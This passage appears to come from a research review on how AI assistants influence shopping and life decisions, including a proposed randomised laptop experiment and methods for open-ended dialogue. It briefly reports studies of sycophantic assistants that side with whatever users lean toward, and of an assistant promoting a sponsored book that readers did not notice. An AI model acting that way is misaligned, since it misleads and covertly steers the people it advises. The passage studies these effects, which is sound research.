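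The products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. Two answers with five products each, two of them shared, would score 2/8, or 0.25. The average was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

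Assistants seem to vary less in the brands they recommend than in the products. An assistant can, for example, keep recommending the same phone maker while changing the phone. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each included their favourite brand in 70% to 76% of responses on average.

ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Most of ChatGPT's shopping answers therefore do more than expose users to a product, which is another reason neutral mentions tend to come from other kinds of conversation.

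Researchers disagree about whether assistants favour popular brands. Malthouse and colleagues found little sign of it, whereas Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found that AI search engines cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. They disagree partly because they measured popularity differently. Monaco and colleagues used how often people in Italy searched Google for a brand, while Malthouse and colleagues used a market research firm's score for how readily consumers think of it. When Malthouse and colleagues looked at Google searches, they too found that more-searched brands ranked higher.

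An audit cannot measure influence, because no user sees the answers. But the variation that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found could help researchers who have browsing records. If two people ask the same question and chance determines which phone the assistant mentions to each, comparing what they do next comes close to an experiment. The researchers would have to make sure the two conversations did not differ in other ways, such as in what the assistant had stored about each user.

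### What users say about following suggestions

Surveys seem to conflict on how often people accept an assistant's suggestions. In the research Broderick describes, consumers rejected about six in ten suggested products. But EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* cites an Envision Horizons survey in which half of AI shoppers had at least sometimes switched from their usual brand because of an AI recommendation. According to Lab42's *How AI Recommendations Are Changing Brand Choice*, 42% of AI shoppers had bought something AI recommended.

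These results are compatible because the first counts products and the others count people. If an assistant lists five laptops and a student buys one, the student has turned down 80% of the suggestions but still followed the advice. Someone who took an assistant's advice for only one purchase in fifty still counts as having bought something it recommended.

Answers also depend on the question. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for products such as household supplies. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* reports that when Envision Horizons asked people whether they were comfortable buying mainly on an AI recommendation, 37% said yes for everyday household items but only 6% for baby products.

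WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity but consumer trust still lags* cites the company Product.ai's figure that 86% of shoppers check AI recommendations elsewhere before buying. That fits the browsing records, in which most visits to a recommended store did not come through the assistant's link. Nosto's *Two-thirds of shoppers now open to using AI assistants* reports a survey in which 69% of people who had received irrelevant suggestions said they had given up on an assistant and searched elsewhere.

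Nosto sells technology to online shops, and Product.ai is also in the shopping business, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. Lab42's sample is small. Lab42 reports that AI had changed a purchase decision for 139 people, more than half of the AI shoppers in its sample, so the sample included fewer than 280 AI shoppers.

More fundamentally, surveys can measure this influence only if people know what they would have bought otherwise. Most readers in the eBook experiment did not notice that the assistant was promoting a sponsored book, so they could hardly have reported its influence.

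One question in the Envision Horizons survey helps separate exposure from information. 51% of AI shoppers said they had decided not to buy a product because an assistant raised concerns about it. They already had the product in mind, so exposure cannot explain the decision. The most likely reason is that their beliefs about the product changed. The eBook assistants' caveats about rival books may have worked the same way.

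### Agreement with the experiments

The browsing records support the finding of the MovieLens and eBook experiments that recommending an option has more effect than just displaying or mentioning it. The eBook experiment used random assignment but involved no real spending, while the browsing study observed real shopping without random assignment, so the same flaw is unlikely to have produced both results.

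The studies disagree about how much exposure contributes. Its share appears to be 30% to 46% in the browsing records, but 10% on MovieLens by the stricter measure. One reason may be that people can search for a brand out of curiosity alone, whereas watching a film is the final choice. Consistent with this, exposure's share was smallest for visits to retailers' pages, the step closest to buying, and exposure also mattered less for the later step in the Zomato experiment. But the estimates for retailers' pages are too imprecise to establish a pattern.

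Larger panels would make these estimates more precise, and purchase records would show whether the visits lead to sales. But neither would show whether the assistant had reminded buyers of Garmin or improved their opinion of its watches.

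## How the design could be adapted to a conversational assistant

MovieLens had an exposure-only group and recorded beliefs about films that users did not choose, but it had no conversation. The eBook experiment had conversations but recorded beliefs only about the book each reader chose. A single experiment could include conversations, an exposure-only group, and questions about the options users did not choose. Nobody has run the protocol proposed below, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

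Researchers can already randomise conversations within each person. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 American adults make ten decisions each, such as how much to invest in a fund or give to a stranger. They randomised whether people made each decision alone, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with one instructed to support whatever they were leaning towards. This measures the total effect of a conversation on a decision. To separate exposure from information, researchers also have to randomise what the assistant does with each option.

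The design is easiest to adapt when the user makes one purchase from a fixed catalogue in one sitting, because researchers then know every option the assistant could bring up and every fact it could give.

### Two blocks of four laptops

Researchers recruit students who plan to buy a laptop soon and prepare a catalogue of perhaps 60 models, with a data sheet for each. Each student states their budget, what the laptop is for and how heavy it can be. They also type the names of any laptops they are already considering, which records their consideration set without showing them new options.

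A program predicts how well each model fits the student's needs, takes the eight best and splits them by rank into two blocks of four. Within each block, chance gives each laptop a different treatment:

- Withheld. The assistant does not mention the laptop, which stays in the catalogue.
- Listed. The assistant names it as one of the laptops in the catalogue and adds nothing. These laptops are the exposure-only group.
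- Endorsed. The assistant recommends it but gives no reasons.
- Argued for. The assistant recommends it, makes a case for it and answers the student's objections.

If the first block contains laptops K, L, M and R, the assistant might be randomly assigned to withhold R, list M, endorse L and argue for K. All 24 possible arrangements are equally likely. The four laptops suit the student about equally well, so a better fit cannot explain why students more often choose the laptops the assistant argues for.

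With two blocks, each student has two laptops in each group. A third block would provide more data, but the assistant would then have to recommend six laptops at once, which few students would take seriously.

Each laptop keeps its treatment for the whole session. Salvi and colleagues took a similar precaution with eBooks. Their program never returned the same book twice, so a sponsored book could not reappear later as an ordinary one.

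The assistant uses only facts from the data sheets, so its arguments can be truthful. But students will assume it has a reason to prefer the K, when the K was picked at random from four similar laptops. Researchers therefore have to explain this at the end and let students change their choice.

### From the first question to the final choice

Each session has six steps:

1. The student sees the name, picture and price of the six laptops that are not withheld. For each, they state the chance that they would rate it at least 8 out of 10 after a month's use, and the chance that they would rate it at least 5.
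2. The student talks to the assistant for about ten minutes.
3. The student answers the same questions about the six laptops again.
4. The student chooses any laptop from the full catalogue, or none.
5. The student answers the questions about the two withheld laptops.
6. The researchers explain the experiment, and the student can change their choice.

Students can be asked how likely they are to rate each laptop at least 5, and how likely they are to rate it at least 8. The two answers can show whether a student's expectation rose or they just became more certain. Suppose a student expects to rate the K about 6.5. If they become more certain of that, the chance of at least 5 goes up and the chance of at least 8 goes down. If they come to expect a better laptop, both chances go up.

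The questions about withheld laptops have to come after the choice because asking about a laptop exposes the student to it. These answers cannot explain the choice, but they are a rough check on the matching. If students expect much less of the withheld laptops than they first expected of the others, the blocks may have been poorly matched.

Asking about all six laptops also fills the main gap in the eBook experiment. Suppose the average reported chance of a rating of at least 8 rises from 50% to 60% for laptops the assistant argued for and from 50% to 52% for those it only listed. The argued-for laptops gain 8 percentage points more, but the difference would be the same if the assistant left opinions of them unchanged and lowered the listed laptops from 50% to 42%. Users' answers before and after the conversation would show whether the assistant raised opinions of one laptop or lowered opinions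 of another. To detect a change in preferences, researchers would also ask users to choose between pairs of other laptops, with all the facts displayed, before and after the conversation.

Real stakes give students a reason to choose carefully. One student in fifty, drawn at random, could win a prize worth £900. Winners would get the laptop they chose and the rest in cash, or the full amount in cash if they chose no laptop. With about 735 students, that would cost roughly £13,000. Recruiting people who already want a laptop matters because otherwise most might take the cash, as most eBook readers took the dollar.

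The conversation also needs controls. Pictures of all six laptops stay on the screen, in random order and at the same size. The assistant will mention the argued-for laptops more often, so it brings up the listed and endorsed ones again from time to time, without adding anything about them. If the student asks about a listed laptop, the assistant gives the relevant fact from the data sheet. Students cannot leave the browser window, a restriction that Akbulut and colleagues used to stop participants from looking up invented organisations. Here it would stop students from reading about the withheld laptops elsewhere, but it would also make the task less like ordinary shopping.

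Neutral wording needs as much care as persuasive wording. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared a chatbot that argued for a moderate view on American support for Ukraine with a supposedly neutral one. The neutral chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing view, so it could account for some of the 20-point difference in polarization between the groups. In the laptop experiment, a list that called the M "another good option" would similarly turn exposure into a mild endorsement.

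### Checking what the assistant delivered

An assistant instructed to argue for the K may not do so. The student may change the subject, or the assistant may give the wrong battery life or praise a laptop it should only have listed. Researchers therefore check each transcript and record, for each laptop, how often the assistant mentioned it, whether the assistant recommended it, what facts and reasons the assistant gave, and whether it criticised a rival.

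Language models can do most of this work. Salvi and colleagues used three models to detect eleven persuasive tactics and counted a tactic only if all three detected it. Compared with the judgements of two human coders, the results had an average F1 score of 0.90. This score penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. One of the two lowest scores, 0.80, was for recognising flat, minimal descriptions. Listed laptops should get such descriptions, so people should check a larger sample of those. Neither the models nor the people should have access to the student's choice.

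What the assistant says also depends on the student. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the option the participant was leaning toward. The difference was already 23 points in the assistant's first reply to a standard opening message. A student who wants a light laptop will probably hear a better case for the light K than for a heavy rival. That student would have been more likely to choose the K even without the assistant.

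For this reason, researchers should compare laptops by the treatment that chance assigned, not by what the transcript contains. Suppose the assistant makes its case for 80 of every 100 laptops assigned to argument, while the student shows no interest in the other 20 and moves on. Students choose 19% of the 80 and 4% of the 20, which makes 16% overall. If students choose 10% of endorsed laptops, comparing that with 19% would suggest that argument adds 9 points. But the endorsed group still includes laptops that didn't interest the student. The fair comparison is 16% with 10%, a gain of 6 points.

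The transcripts show what share of the laptops the assistant actually argued for, so the same correction can be made as on MovieLens. Dividing the 6-point gain by this share gives a gain of $6/0.8 = 7.5$ points for the 80 laptops that the assistant did argue for.

### A worked example

To keep the sums simple, suppose nobody chooses a laptop from outside their eight. The table shows how often students choose each laptop.

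| Treatment | Choice rate per laptop | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 4% | | |
| Listed | 7% | 3 points | Exposure |
| Endorsed | 10% | 3 points | A recommendation without reasons |
| Argued for | 16% | 6 points | Arguments and discussion |

Each student has two laptops in each group, so $2 \times (4 + 7 + 10 + 16) = 74\%$ of students choose a laptop and 26% choose nothing. Arguing for a laptop raises its choice rate from 4% to 16%. Of those 12 points, 3 come from exposure, 3 from endorsement and 6 from argument. MovieLens would have combined the effects of endorsement and argument, because its top picks came with a predicted rating and a link to more information.

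The names that students typed in at the start can help test whether the 3-point exposure effect comes from widening the consideration set. If it does, listing a laptop should have little effect on students who already had it in mind. If the effect is just as large for them, the listing is probably acting as a reminder or as a sign of quality.

Argued-for laptops have a choice rate 9 points higher than listed ones. To estimate how much of this comes from changed beliefs, researchers need to know how strongly beliefs affect choice. Suppose each extra point of belief (a one-point higher chance of a rating of at least 8) goes with 0.8 points of choice. Argued-for laptops gained 8 more points of belief than listed ones, so belief accounts for

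$$8 \times 0.8 = 6.4$$

of the 9 points, or 71%. The other 2.6 points could come from extra mentions, a wish to follow advice, a preference shift or changes in certainty that the main question missed.

The 9-point gap comes from random assignment, but the 6.4 points also depend on several assumptions:

- Beliefs cause choices to the extent that the 0.8 suggests. If a student's fondness for a brand raises both, the 0.8 is too high.
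- Beliefs matter equally for listed and argued-for laptops. A student who has just discussed the K may act on their opinion of it more readily.
- Each extra point of belief has the same effect. This can hold only over a short range. With an average choice rate of 7%, a laptop whose belief score is 10 points below average would have a choice rate of −1%. With real data, researchers would have to fit a curve.
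- The answers measure beliefs accurately. Random errors in the answers would make the 0.8 too low.

The result is sensitive to the first of these assumptions. Belief accounts for 4 of the 9 points if each point of belief adds only 0.5 points of choice, and for all 9 if it adds 1.125. Researchers should therefore report a range of estimates.

Because each student picks at most one laptop, a treatment that draws students to one laptop also draws them away from the others, which exaggerates the gaps between the choice rates. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by assigning treatments to whole decisions rather than to individual options. A laptop study could similarly have each student also choose headphones, a chair and a monitor, with a different treatment for each purchase. That would take longer, and the conversation about one purchase could still affect the next choice.

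### How many students it would take

The hardest difference to detect in the example is the one between listed and endorsed laptops, 7% against 10%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while limiting the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The number of laptops needed in each group is then approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

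where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two choice rates. With 0.07 and 0.10, this comes to about 1,350. Each student supplies two laptops per group, so the experiment needs about 675 students.

This calculation treats each laptop as independent evidence, but a student who chooses an endorsed laptop cannot also choose a listed one. By chance alone, a high rate for one group therefore tends to go with a low rate for the other, which makes the difference between them noisier than the calculation assumes. The last column of the table accounts for this.

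| Comparison | Laptops per group | Students, if choices were independent | Students, if each picks at most one laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld and listed (4% and 7%) | 900 | 450 | 470 |
| Listed and endorsed (7% and 10%) | 1,350 | 675 | 735 |
| Endorsed and argued for (10% and 16%) | 490 | 245 | 275 |

For the same reason, researchers should treat students, not laptops, as the independent units when they analyse the results. Aridor and colleagues did the same with users when they calculated the uncertainty of most of their MovieLens estimates.

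About 735 students would be enough to detect each of these differences, but not to measure exposure's share of the total precisely. The estimate in the example is 25%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 39%. Smaller effects would require many more students, about 2,500 by the first calculation if endorsement added 1.5 points instead of 3.

Salvi and colleagues recruited about 400 readers per condition for the eBook experiment so that they could detect differences of around 10 points. Researchers planning the laptop study would need more realistic choice rates than the invented ones used here, preferably from a pilot. They could also consult *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023), which discusses typical effect sizes and recommends sample sizes for experiments that give people information. They should also register the main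 comparisons in advance and specify how they will measure choice, since the MovieLens results depended heavily on the measure used.

### A group that reads a static page

The first extension would test whether conversation has an effect beyond that of the facts it contains. A second group of students reads a page instead of talking to the assistant. Researchers pair each reader with a student from the conversation group who has similar needs, and show the reader the same eight laptops with the same treatments. The page includes every fact and recommendation from that student's conversation and is about the same length.

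Earlier results conflict on whether conversation persuades people more than reading does. Hackenburg and colleagues found political conversations more persuasive than a short message, but Walter found no significant difference in a second experiment, on immigration. One group talked with a chatbot, another talked with paid human persuaders, and a third read a list of arguments that the chatbot and the persuaders could also use. Polarization fell by roughly 10 percentage points in every group. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so Walter could have missed a modest advantage for conversation.

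The extra information in a conversation may explain the disagreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) traced AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts did as well as an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Comparing a conversation with a short page could therefore make conversation look more powerful than it is.

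Researchers would compare beliefs as well as choices. If students who talk to the assistant choose the K more often than students who read, but both groups expect the same of it, the difference probably comes from something other than a better opinion of the K, such as reluctance to turn down advice after a friendly chat. If the students who talk to the assistant also expect more of the K, the assistant may have explained the facts better or tailored them to their worries. Walter's data give some reason to expect that friendliness has only a small effect. People enjoyed talking to the chatbot more than reading, but changes of opinion were associated with learning something new and trusting the source, not with enjoyment.

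This comparison needs more students because each student either reads or talks. Suppose 32% of talkers choose one of the two argued-for laptops (16% each), compared with 26% of readers. Detecting that difference would take about 900 students in each group.

### Whether beliefs became more accurate

The second extension would test whether students' beliefs moved closer to the truth. After the choice, researchers would lend some students one of the six laptops, chosen at random, for a month and then ask them to rate it.

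Suppose the assistant argues for certain laptops, and students' average stated chance of rating them at least 8 rises from 50% to 60%. If 53% of the students who borrow one of these laptops rate it at least 8, then students were on average 3 points too pessimistic before the conversation and 7 points too optimistic after it.

Averages can hide large individual errors, so researchers also need to score each forecast. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be a student's stated chance before and after the conversation, as fractions, and let $y$ be 1 if they give the laptop at least 8 and 0 if not. The improvement is

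$$(b_0 - y)^2 - (b_1 - y)^2.$$

A student who raises their estimated probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and then rates the laptop 9 reduces their squared error by $0.25 - 0.16 = 0.09$. A student who makes the same change but rates it 6 increases their squared error by 0.11. If every student made this change and 53% rated the laptop at least 8, the average improvement would be −0.004, a slight loss of accuracy.

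The laptops the assistant argues for are chosen at random within each block, so on average they are as good as the listed ones. If borrowers still rate the two groups differently, the assistant's arguments have affected how borrowers judge a laptop after using it. Their ratings of listed laptops would then be the better standard for judging accuracy.

Expert ratings are cheaper than lending laptops, but they suit only some questions. Laboratory tests can show whether a student's estimate of battery life improved, but not whether the student will like the keyboard. In an earlier version of *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) found that filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations helped buyers with different tastes, whom ordinary ratings had not helped. To judge how well a laptop suits a student overall, researchers could therefore use ratings from owners with similar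 needs.

An assistant can improve accuracy even if its advice is slanted. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary assistant tended to take the user's side, but conversations with it still improved answers by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, both on those tasks and on tasks where the best choice depended on taste. Greater confidence is therefore not enough to show that students' beliefs have become more accurate.

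Most students will not borrow a laptop, but researchers can still find out whether the students' new beliefs last. Walter ran a disguised follow-up about a month after the first experiment, and about 70% of the original participants took part. Researchers could use a similar survey to ask students about the laptops they did not choose.

### A group without belief questions

The third extension would add a group of students to measure the effect of asking about beliefs. These students would have the same conversation and face the same choice, but nobody would ask what they expect of any laptop until after they had chosen.

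The effect of asking could be large compared with the effect of exposure. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of whether asking people what they intend or expect to do changes what they do. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, this would raise a choice rate of 5% to about 7.5%. That 2.5-point increase would be most of the 3 points credited to exposure in the worked example.

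The true effect may well be smaller. Asking students how they would rate a laptop differs from asking whether they intend to buy it. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, also note that their own review reached a different conclusion from this one. They think the case for using such questions to improve public health is limited.

Suppose students who answer no belief questions choose 5% of listed laptops instead of 7%, and still choose 4% of withheld ones. Then the assistant's list accounts for only 1 point of the original 3-point gap, and the questions account for the other 2. Detecting the questions' effect would take about 1,030 students in each group, because the share of students who choose a listed laptop would only fall from 14% to 10%.

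The questions could also change how students respond to arguments. Researchers can test this by comparing the gap between argued-for and listed laptops among students who answered the questions and students who did not. If the gap is 9 points in the first group and 13 in the second, the main experiment understates how much an assistant influences people who simply ask for advice.

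## Where the design fails in open-ended dialogue

In the laptop experiment, researchers write the catalogue, decide what the assistant does with each laptop and observe a clear purchase at the end. When a nurse asks an assistant whether to leave a job, nobody has a list of the nurse's options, the advice depends on what the nurse says, and the decision may take months. These differences make all four assumptions behind the split between exposure and information harder to defend: equal exposure (1), no interference (2), questions that only expose (3) and treatments delivered as assigned (4). Even if all four held, the design would miss some kinds of influence.

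### Options without a catalogue

On MovieLens, chance decided which films the site could recommend, but an assistant's suggestions can depend on what the user has said. Suppose a nurse who has complained about colleagues writes, "I dread every shift. Should I quit?", and the assistant suggests a transfer to another ward because of those complaints. A transfer might have appealed to the nurse anyway, so comparing options the assistant raised with options it didn't would overstate its influence. Assumption 4 doesn't apply here because nobody assigned a treatment.

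Researchers can partly adapt the design to open-ended dialogue by listing a few broad courses of action in advance and randomizing which ones the assistant brings up. For a nurse considering whether to leave a job, these might be staying, changing the job from within, looking elsewhere and leaving without another job. But options this broad are vague. "Changing the job from within" covers both a transfer and shorter hours, so a nurse who rates it more highly after the conversation may only have a different change in mind.

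The belief statements that Shen and colleagues used have a similar drawback. Answers to a fixed statement can be compared across users, but the nurse's answer to the claim that overworking can improve life outcomes would reveal little about what the nurse expects from leaving the ward.

Even with a fixed list of options, naming one may slightly recommend it, as merely mentioning a product can. A nurse who asks for advice and hears "You could take a sabbatical" can reasonably infer that a sabbatical is a sensible idea for someone in their position. This breaks assumption 3, which in a conversation has to cover naming an option as well as asking about it. The estimated exposure effect then includes some of the information effect, so the first is too large and the second too small.

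Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* discusses earlier work on unintended inferences of this kind by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, who prefer to embed a natural experiment in the text so that the reader sees the treatment as a matter of chance. The assistant could say that it is drawing three ideas at random from a list, but few people want career advice chosen that way.

A less artificial approach is to measure how much users take the mention of an option as a sign of its merit. The assistant mentions a sabbatical to only half the users, and all of them rate the option after the conversation. The rating question exposes both halves to the idea, so a higher average rating from the half who heard it from the assistant would show that the mention worked partly as a recommendation.

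### Conversations that users help to write

Suppose two nurses each talk to an assistant that has been instructed to argue for leaving their current job. One mentions an offer from a clinic, and the assistant makes a full case for accepting it. The other says that a parent depends on their salary, and most of the conversation is about money. Only the first nurse heard much of the intended argument, even though both were assigned to the same condition.

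*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the problem with a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the chatbot down, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. The traits that shaped each conversation may also affect the opinions researchers measure afterwards.

This breaks assumption 4. As in the laptop experiment, people who already lean towards an option prompt the assistant to make a stronger case for it, so comparing nurses by what they heard would probably overstate the effect of the argument. The comparison can also understate the effect if stubborn users draw out more arguments by objecting to each one. Assumption 1 fails too, because users who like an idea ask about it again and so hear about it more often.

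The remedy is again to compare people by assignment and divide the difference in their outcomes by the difference in what the assistant did. Suppose the instructions raise the share of conversations in which the assistant argues for leaving from 10% to 60%, and the share of nurses who plan to leave from 20% to 25%. The estimated effect of the argument is then $0.05/0.50 = 0.10$, or 10 percentage points.

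Fresh and Shin explain that such a figure applies only to people whose conversations changed because of the instructions. It is also valid only if the instructions did not affect their plans in any other way, for instance by making the assistant warmer, and never made the assistant argue less strongly for leaving than it otherwise would have. Both conditions are hard to guarantee in a free conversation.

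The model may also depart from its assigned role. For example, an assistant that should only list courses of action may urge the nurse to take sick leave and see a doctor after the nurse mentions crying before every shift. That may be good advice, but the assistant is now recommending options it was only supposed to list. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisers struggled to defend some of the wrong answers coherently. Such departures usually make the groups more alike, so the effect of assignment looks smaller than it is.

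Dropping the conversations that went off script would create a new bias, because it would remove the most distressed nurses from one group only. It is better to keep everyone in their assigned group and check how often the assistant kept to its role, as Shen and colleagues did with a sample of conversations. Researchers should also use one version of the model throughout and switch off any memory shared between users. Fresh and Shin point out that a system that learns from earlier participants gives later ones a different treatment.

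A stricter remedy is to let the assistant choose only from prewritten replies. Similar conversations then recur often enough to compare, but the assistant is less like the ones people use. The same reply can also still mean different things to the people who read it. Fresh and Shin note that a message of understanding can come across as sincere after a respectful exchange and as patronising after a dismissive one.

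### Arguments that compare options

The nurse asks whether a sabbatical would help. The assistant answers that it would bring some rest, but the nurse would then return to the same ward, whereas a transfer would solve the problem. This answer argues both against a sabbatical and for a transfer, which violates assumption 2.

The resulting error is largest when there are few options. Suppose $k$ options are equally popular, and an argument raises one option's share of choices by $d$ points at the equal expense of the others. The gap between that option and any other is then

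$$d + \frac{d}{k-1} = d\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

The gap overstates the effect by 25% when there are five options, as in the eBook experiment's displays, and by 100% when the only options are staying and leaving.

Beliefs have the same problem. Criticism of the sabbatical makes the information effect of recommending a transfer look too large.

Researchers could stop the assistant from comparing options, but comparison is much of what people want from advice. It is better to give different users different assistants and, as in the laptop experiment, ask every user about all the main options.

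### Belief questions during a conversation

A study that measures beliefs only before and after a conversation cannot show which message changed the nurse's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) therefore introduces a platform that records people's beliefs at several points during the conversation.

But the belief questions can become part of the conversation. Suppose that halfway through a discussion of shift patterns, the nurse is asked to rate on a slider how likely they would be to feel happier a year after resigning. The nurse had not been thinking of resigning, but brings it up in the next message, and the assistant responds. The question has changed both the nurse's consideration set and what the assistant says. This breaks assumption 3 and would usually overstate the effect of exposure. The bias in the estimated effect of information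 is harder to predict, because someone who has just given a number may stick to it.

When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders, they did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was human. They left the question out partly because most participants had several conversations and asking it could have affected the later ones.

Researchers can again measure the disturbance caused by earlier questions by asking a random half of users only at the end. Asking about several courses of action, including some that the assistant will never mention, also makes it less obvious to users which one matters. However, only the other half of users then provide a record of how their beliefs changed, and longer questionnaires interrupt the conversation more.

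### Influence through framing and over time

An assistant can influence a user's decision before anyone mentions an option. When a user asks about quitting a job, one assistant might reply, "What would you regret more in ten years?" Another might reply, "How many months of expenses could you cover?" The first question may make leaving more attractive, and the second may make it look reckless.

Such framing can steer a decision without praising any option, as Li's slanted questions can. Comparing options within each user would miss this effect because the nurse judges every option after the same opening question. It would also miss a general change in taste.

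Researchers can at least randomise the opening question easily, because no user has responded to the assistant yet. If the nurse writes first, researchers can give everyone the same first message. Fresh and Shin explain that randomising the question identifies the effect of the message, but not of its framing alone. The question about regret may also be warmer and more personal than the one about expenses, so researchers would need many versions of each.

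Early messages may matter more than later ones. In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) analysed an experiment in which 2,085 people read two-part texts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. An argument that the United States had a commitment to Hong Kong meaningfully changed support for the protesters when it came first, but had much less effect when it came second. The texts were short and readers could not reply, so the pattern may not hold in a long conversation.

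Influence can also build up over months. Suppose the nurse complains to the assistant every evening, and it always agrees that the ward sounds unbearable. It never suggests leaving, but by spring the nurse can't imagine staying. If researchers randomised whether the assistant agreed each evening, the effect of the evenings when it agreed would carry over into the evenings when it didn't. Assumption 2 would fail across time, and comparing the two kinds of evening would understate the assistant's influence.

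Jones and colleagues point out that most persuasion experiments use short encounters with an unfamiliar AI, so they could overestimate or underestimate its influence in ordinary use. Their participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start instead of coming to trust it gradually, but five conversations about reasoning questions are weak evidence of how people come to rely on an assistant when they talk to it about their own lives for months.

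The best remedy is to assign people to different assistants for the whole period, much as Shi and colleagues assigned people to conversation topics for 28 days. Such studies are expensive and lose many participants. People may also use other assistants at the same time, which makes the groups more alike.

### Randomising instructions between users

Randomising the assistant's instructions is the simplest response to several of these failures. Fresh and Shin show that this randomisation identifies the effect of using one conversational system instead of another, provided the system stays the same for everyone in a group. Conlon and Schwardmann gave both their chatbots the same instructions, apart from the part that made one more sycophantic. They also randomised whether GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o ran the chatbot, which helps to show whether a result depends on the model.

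Researchers could separate exposure from information by studying one option at a time. One group of nurses would get an assistant that never mentions a sabbatical, a second would get one that mentions it without comment, and a third would get one that recommends it. Each nurse has only one treated option, so the other options no longer serve as a distorted baseline. Mentioning the sabbatical may still imply that it has merit, and some nurses in the first group will think of it themselves.

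This approach needs many more people per option than the laptop experiment does. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of nurses who plan a sabbatical would take about 680 people per group, or roughly 2,040 in all, and we would learn little about any other option.

The effect also reflects everything the instructions change. An assistant that recommends a sabbatical may talk longer and show more sympathy than one that only mentions it. Fresh and Shin add that two assistants could have similar average effects through very different conversations, so the average does not show what happened in either.

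### Randomising a single turn

Researchers can better isolate the effect of a particular message by letting the conversation run freely and intervening once. After the nurse has described the problem, they randomize whether the assistant's next message recommends a sabbatical or asks a neutral question. The randomization cannot affect the earlier conversation, so the groups are alike on average up to that point.

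Fresh and Shin write the effect as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(H_t, a) - Y(H_t, a') \mid Q_t = 1\right].$$

$H_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $a$ and $a'$ are the two possible messages, and $Y$ is the outcome, such as whether the nurse plans a sabbatical. $Q_t = 1$ means the conversation reached a point where the researchers randomise. The effect includes whatever the message leads the nurse and the assistant to say afterwards. It does not apply to conversations that never reach such a point.

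The same message can have different effects in different conversations, but almost every full conversation is unique. Fresh and Shin therefore suggest grouping conversations by a few features. In an invented example, the recommendation raises the share who plan a sabbatical by 10 points among exhausted nurses, 2 points among bored ones and nothing among those with another job offer. If these groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the sample, the average effect is

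$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 5.6 \text{ points.}$$

In a hospital where 20% are exhausted, 30% are bored and 50% have another offer, the average falls to 2.6 points, even though the message has the same effect within each group as before.

The main problem with randomising messages is that they may not fit the conversation. If a nurse has just explained that they can't afford unpaid leave, a randomly chosen recommendation to take a sabbatical makes the assistant look inattentive. Researchers can randomise only among messages that make sense at that point, but then they learn nothing about the conversations they leave out.

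### Showing one user's conversation to another

Another remedy is to have people read conversations they took no part in. Researchers record conversations between nurses and assistants, with consent, and randomly assign several other nurses to read each one. The readers' own traits cannot have shaped the text, so any differences beyond chance in what readers of different conversations believe afterwards are effects of the text.

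Fong and Grimmer's framework requires that people not choose the text they read. A live user even writes half of the text, which violates this condition. Randomly assigning conversations to readers restores it.

But having people read someone else's conversation measures its effect on a bystander. A reader without dependants, for example, sees advice tailored to a nurse who supports a parent. Readers also don't put their own views into words. Fresh and Shin cite research suggesting that what people say can change their later beliefs, partly because they want to be consistent. After writing "I dread every shift", the original nurse may find it harder to defend the ward the next day. Readers' responses therefore probably understate the influence of a live conversation, although readers who are less attached to the ward could be easier to persuade.

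*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment close to this design. It randomly assigned 200 people to read prewritten paragraphs from a human or an AI, or to discuss the topics live with a human or an AI on Telegram. The experiment can compare reading with talking, but the readers did not see other participants' conversations. With about 50 people per condition, it could reliably detect only large differences.

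Researchers could combine the two approaches by having everyone read someone else's conversation and then talk to an assistant about their own job. That would show whether what people read changes what they ask.

### Treating text as the treatment

Random assignment of texts still does not show which feature of a text had the effect. Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented figures for negative campaign advertisements. Negativity lowers turnout from 40% to 35% for ads that do not focus on policy, and from 50% to 39% for ads that do. Half of the ads focus on policy, so the true average effect is a fall of 8 percentage points.

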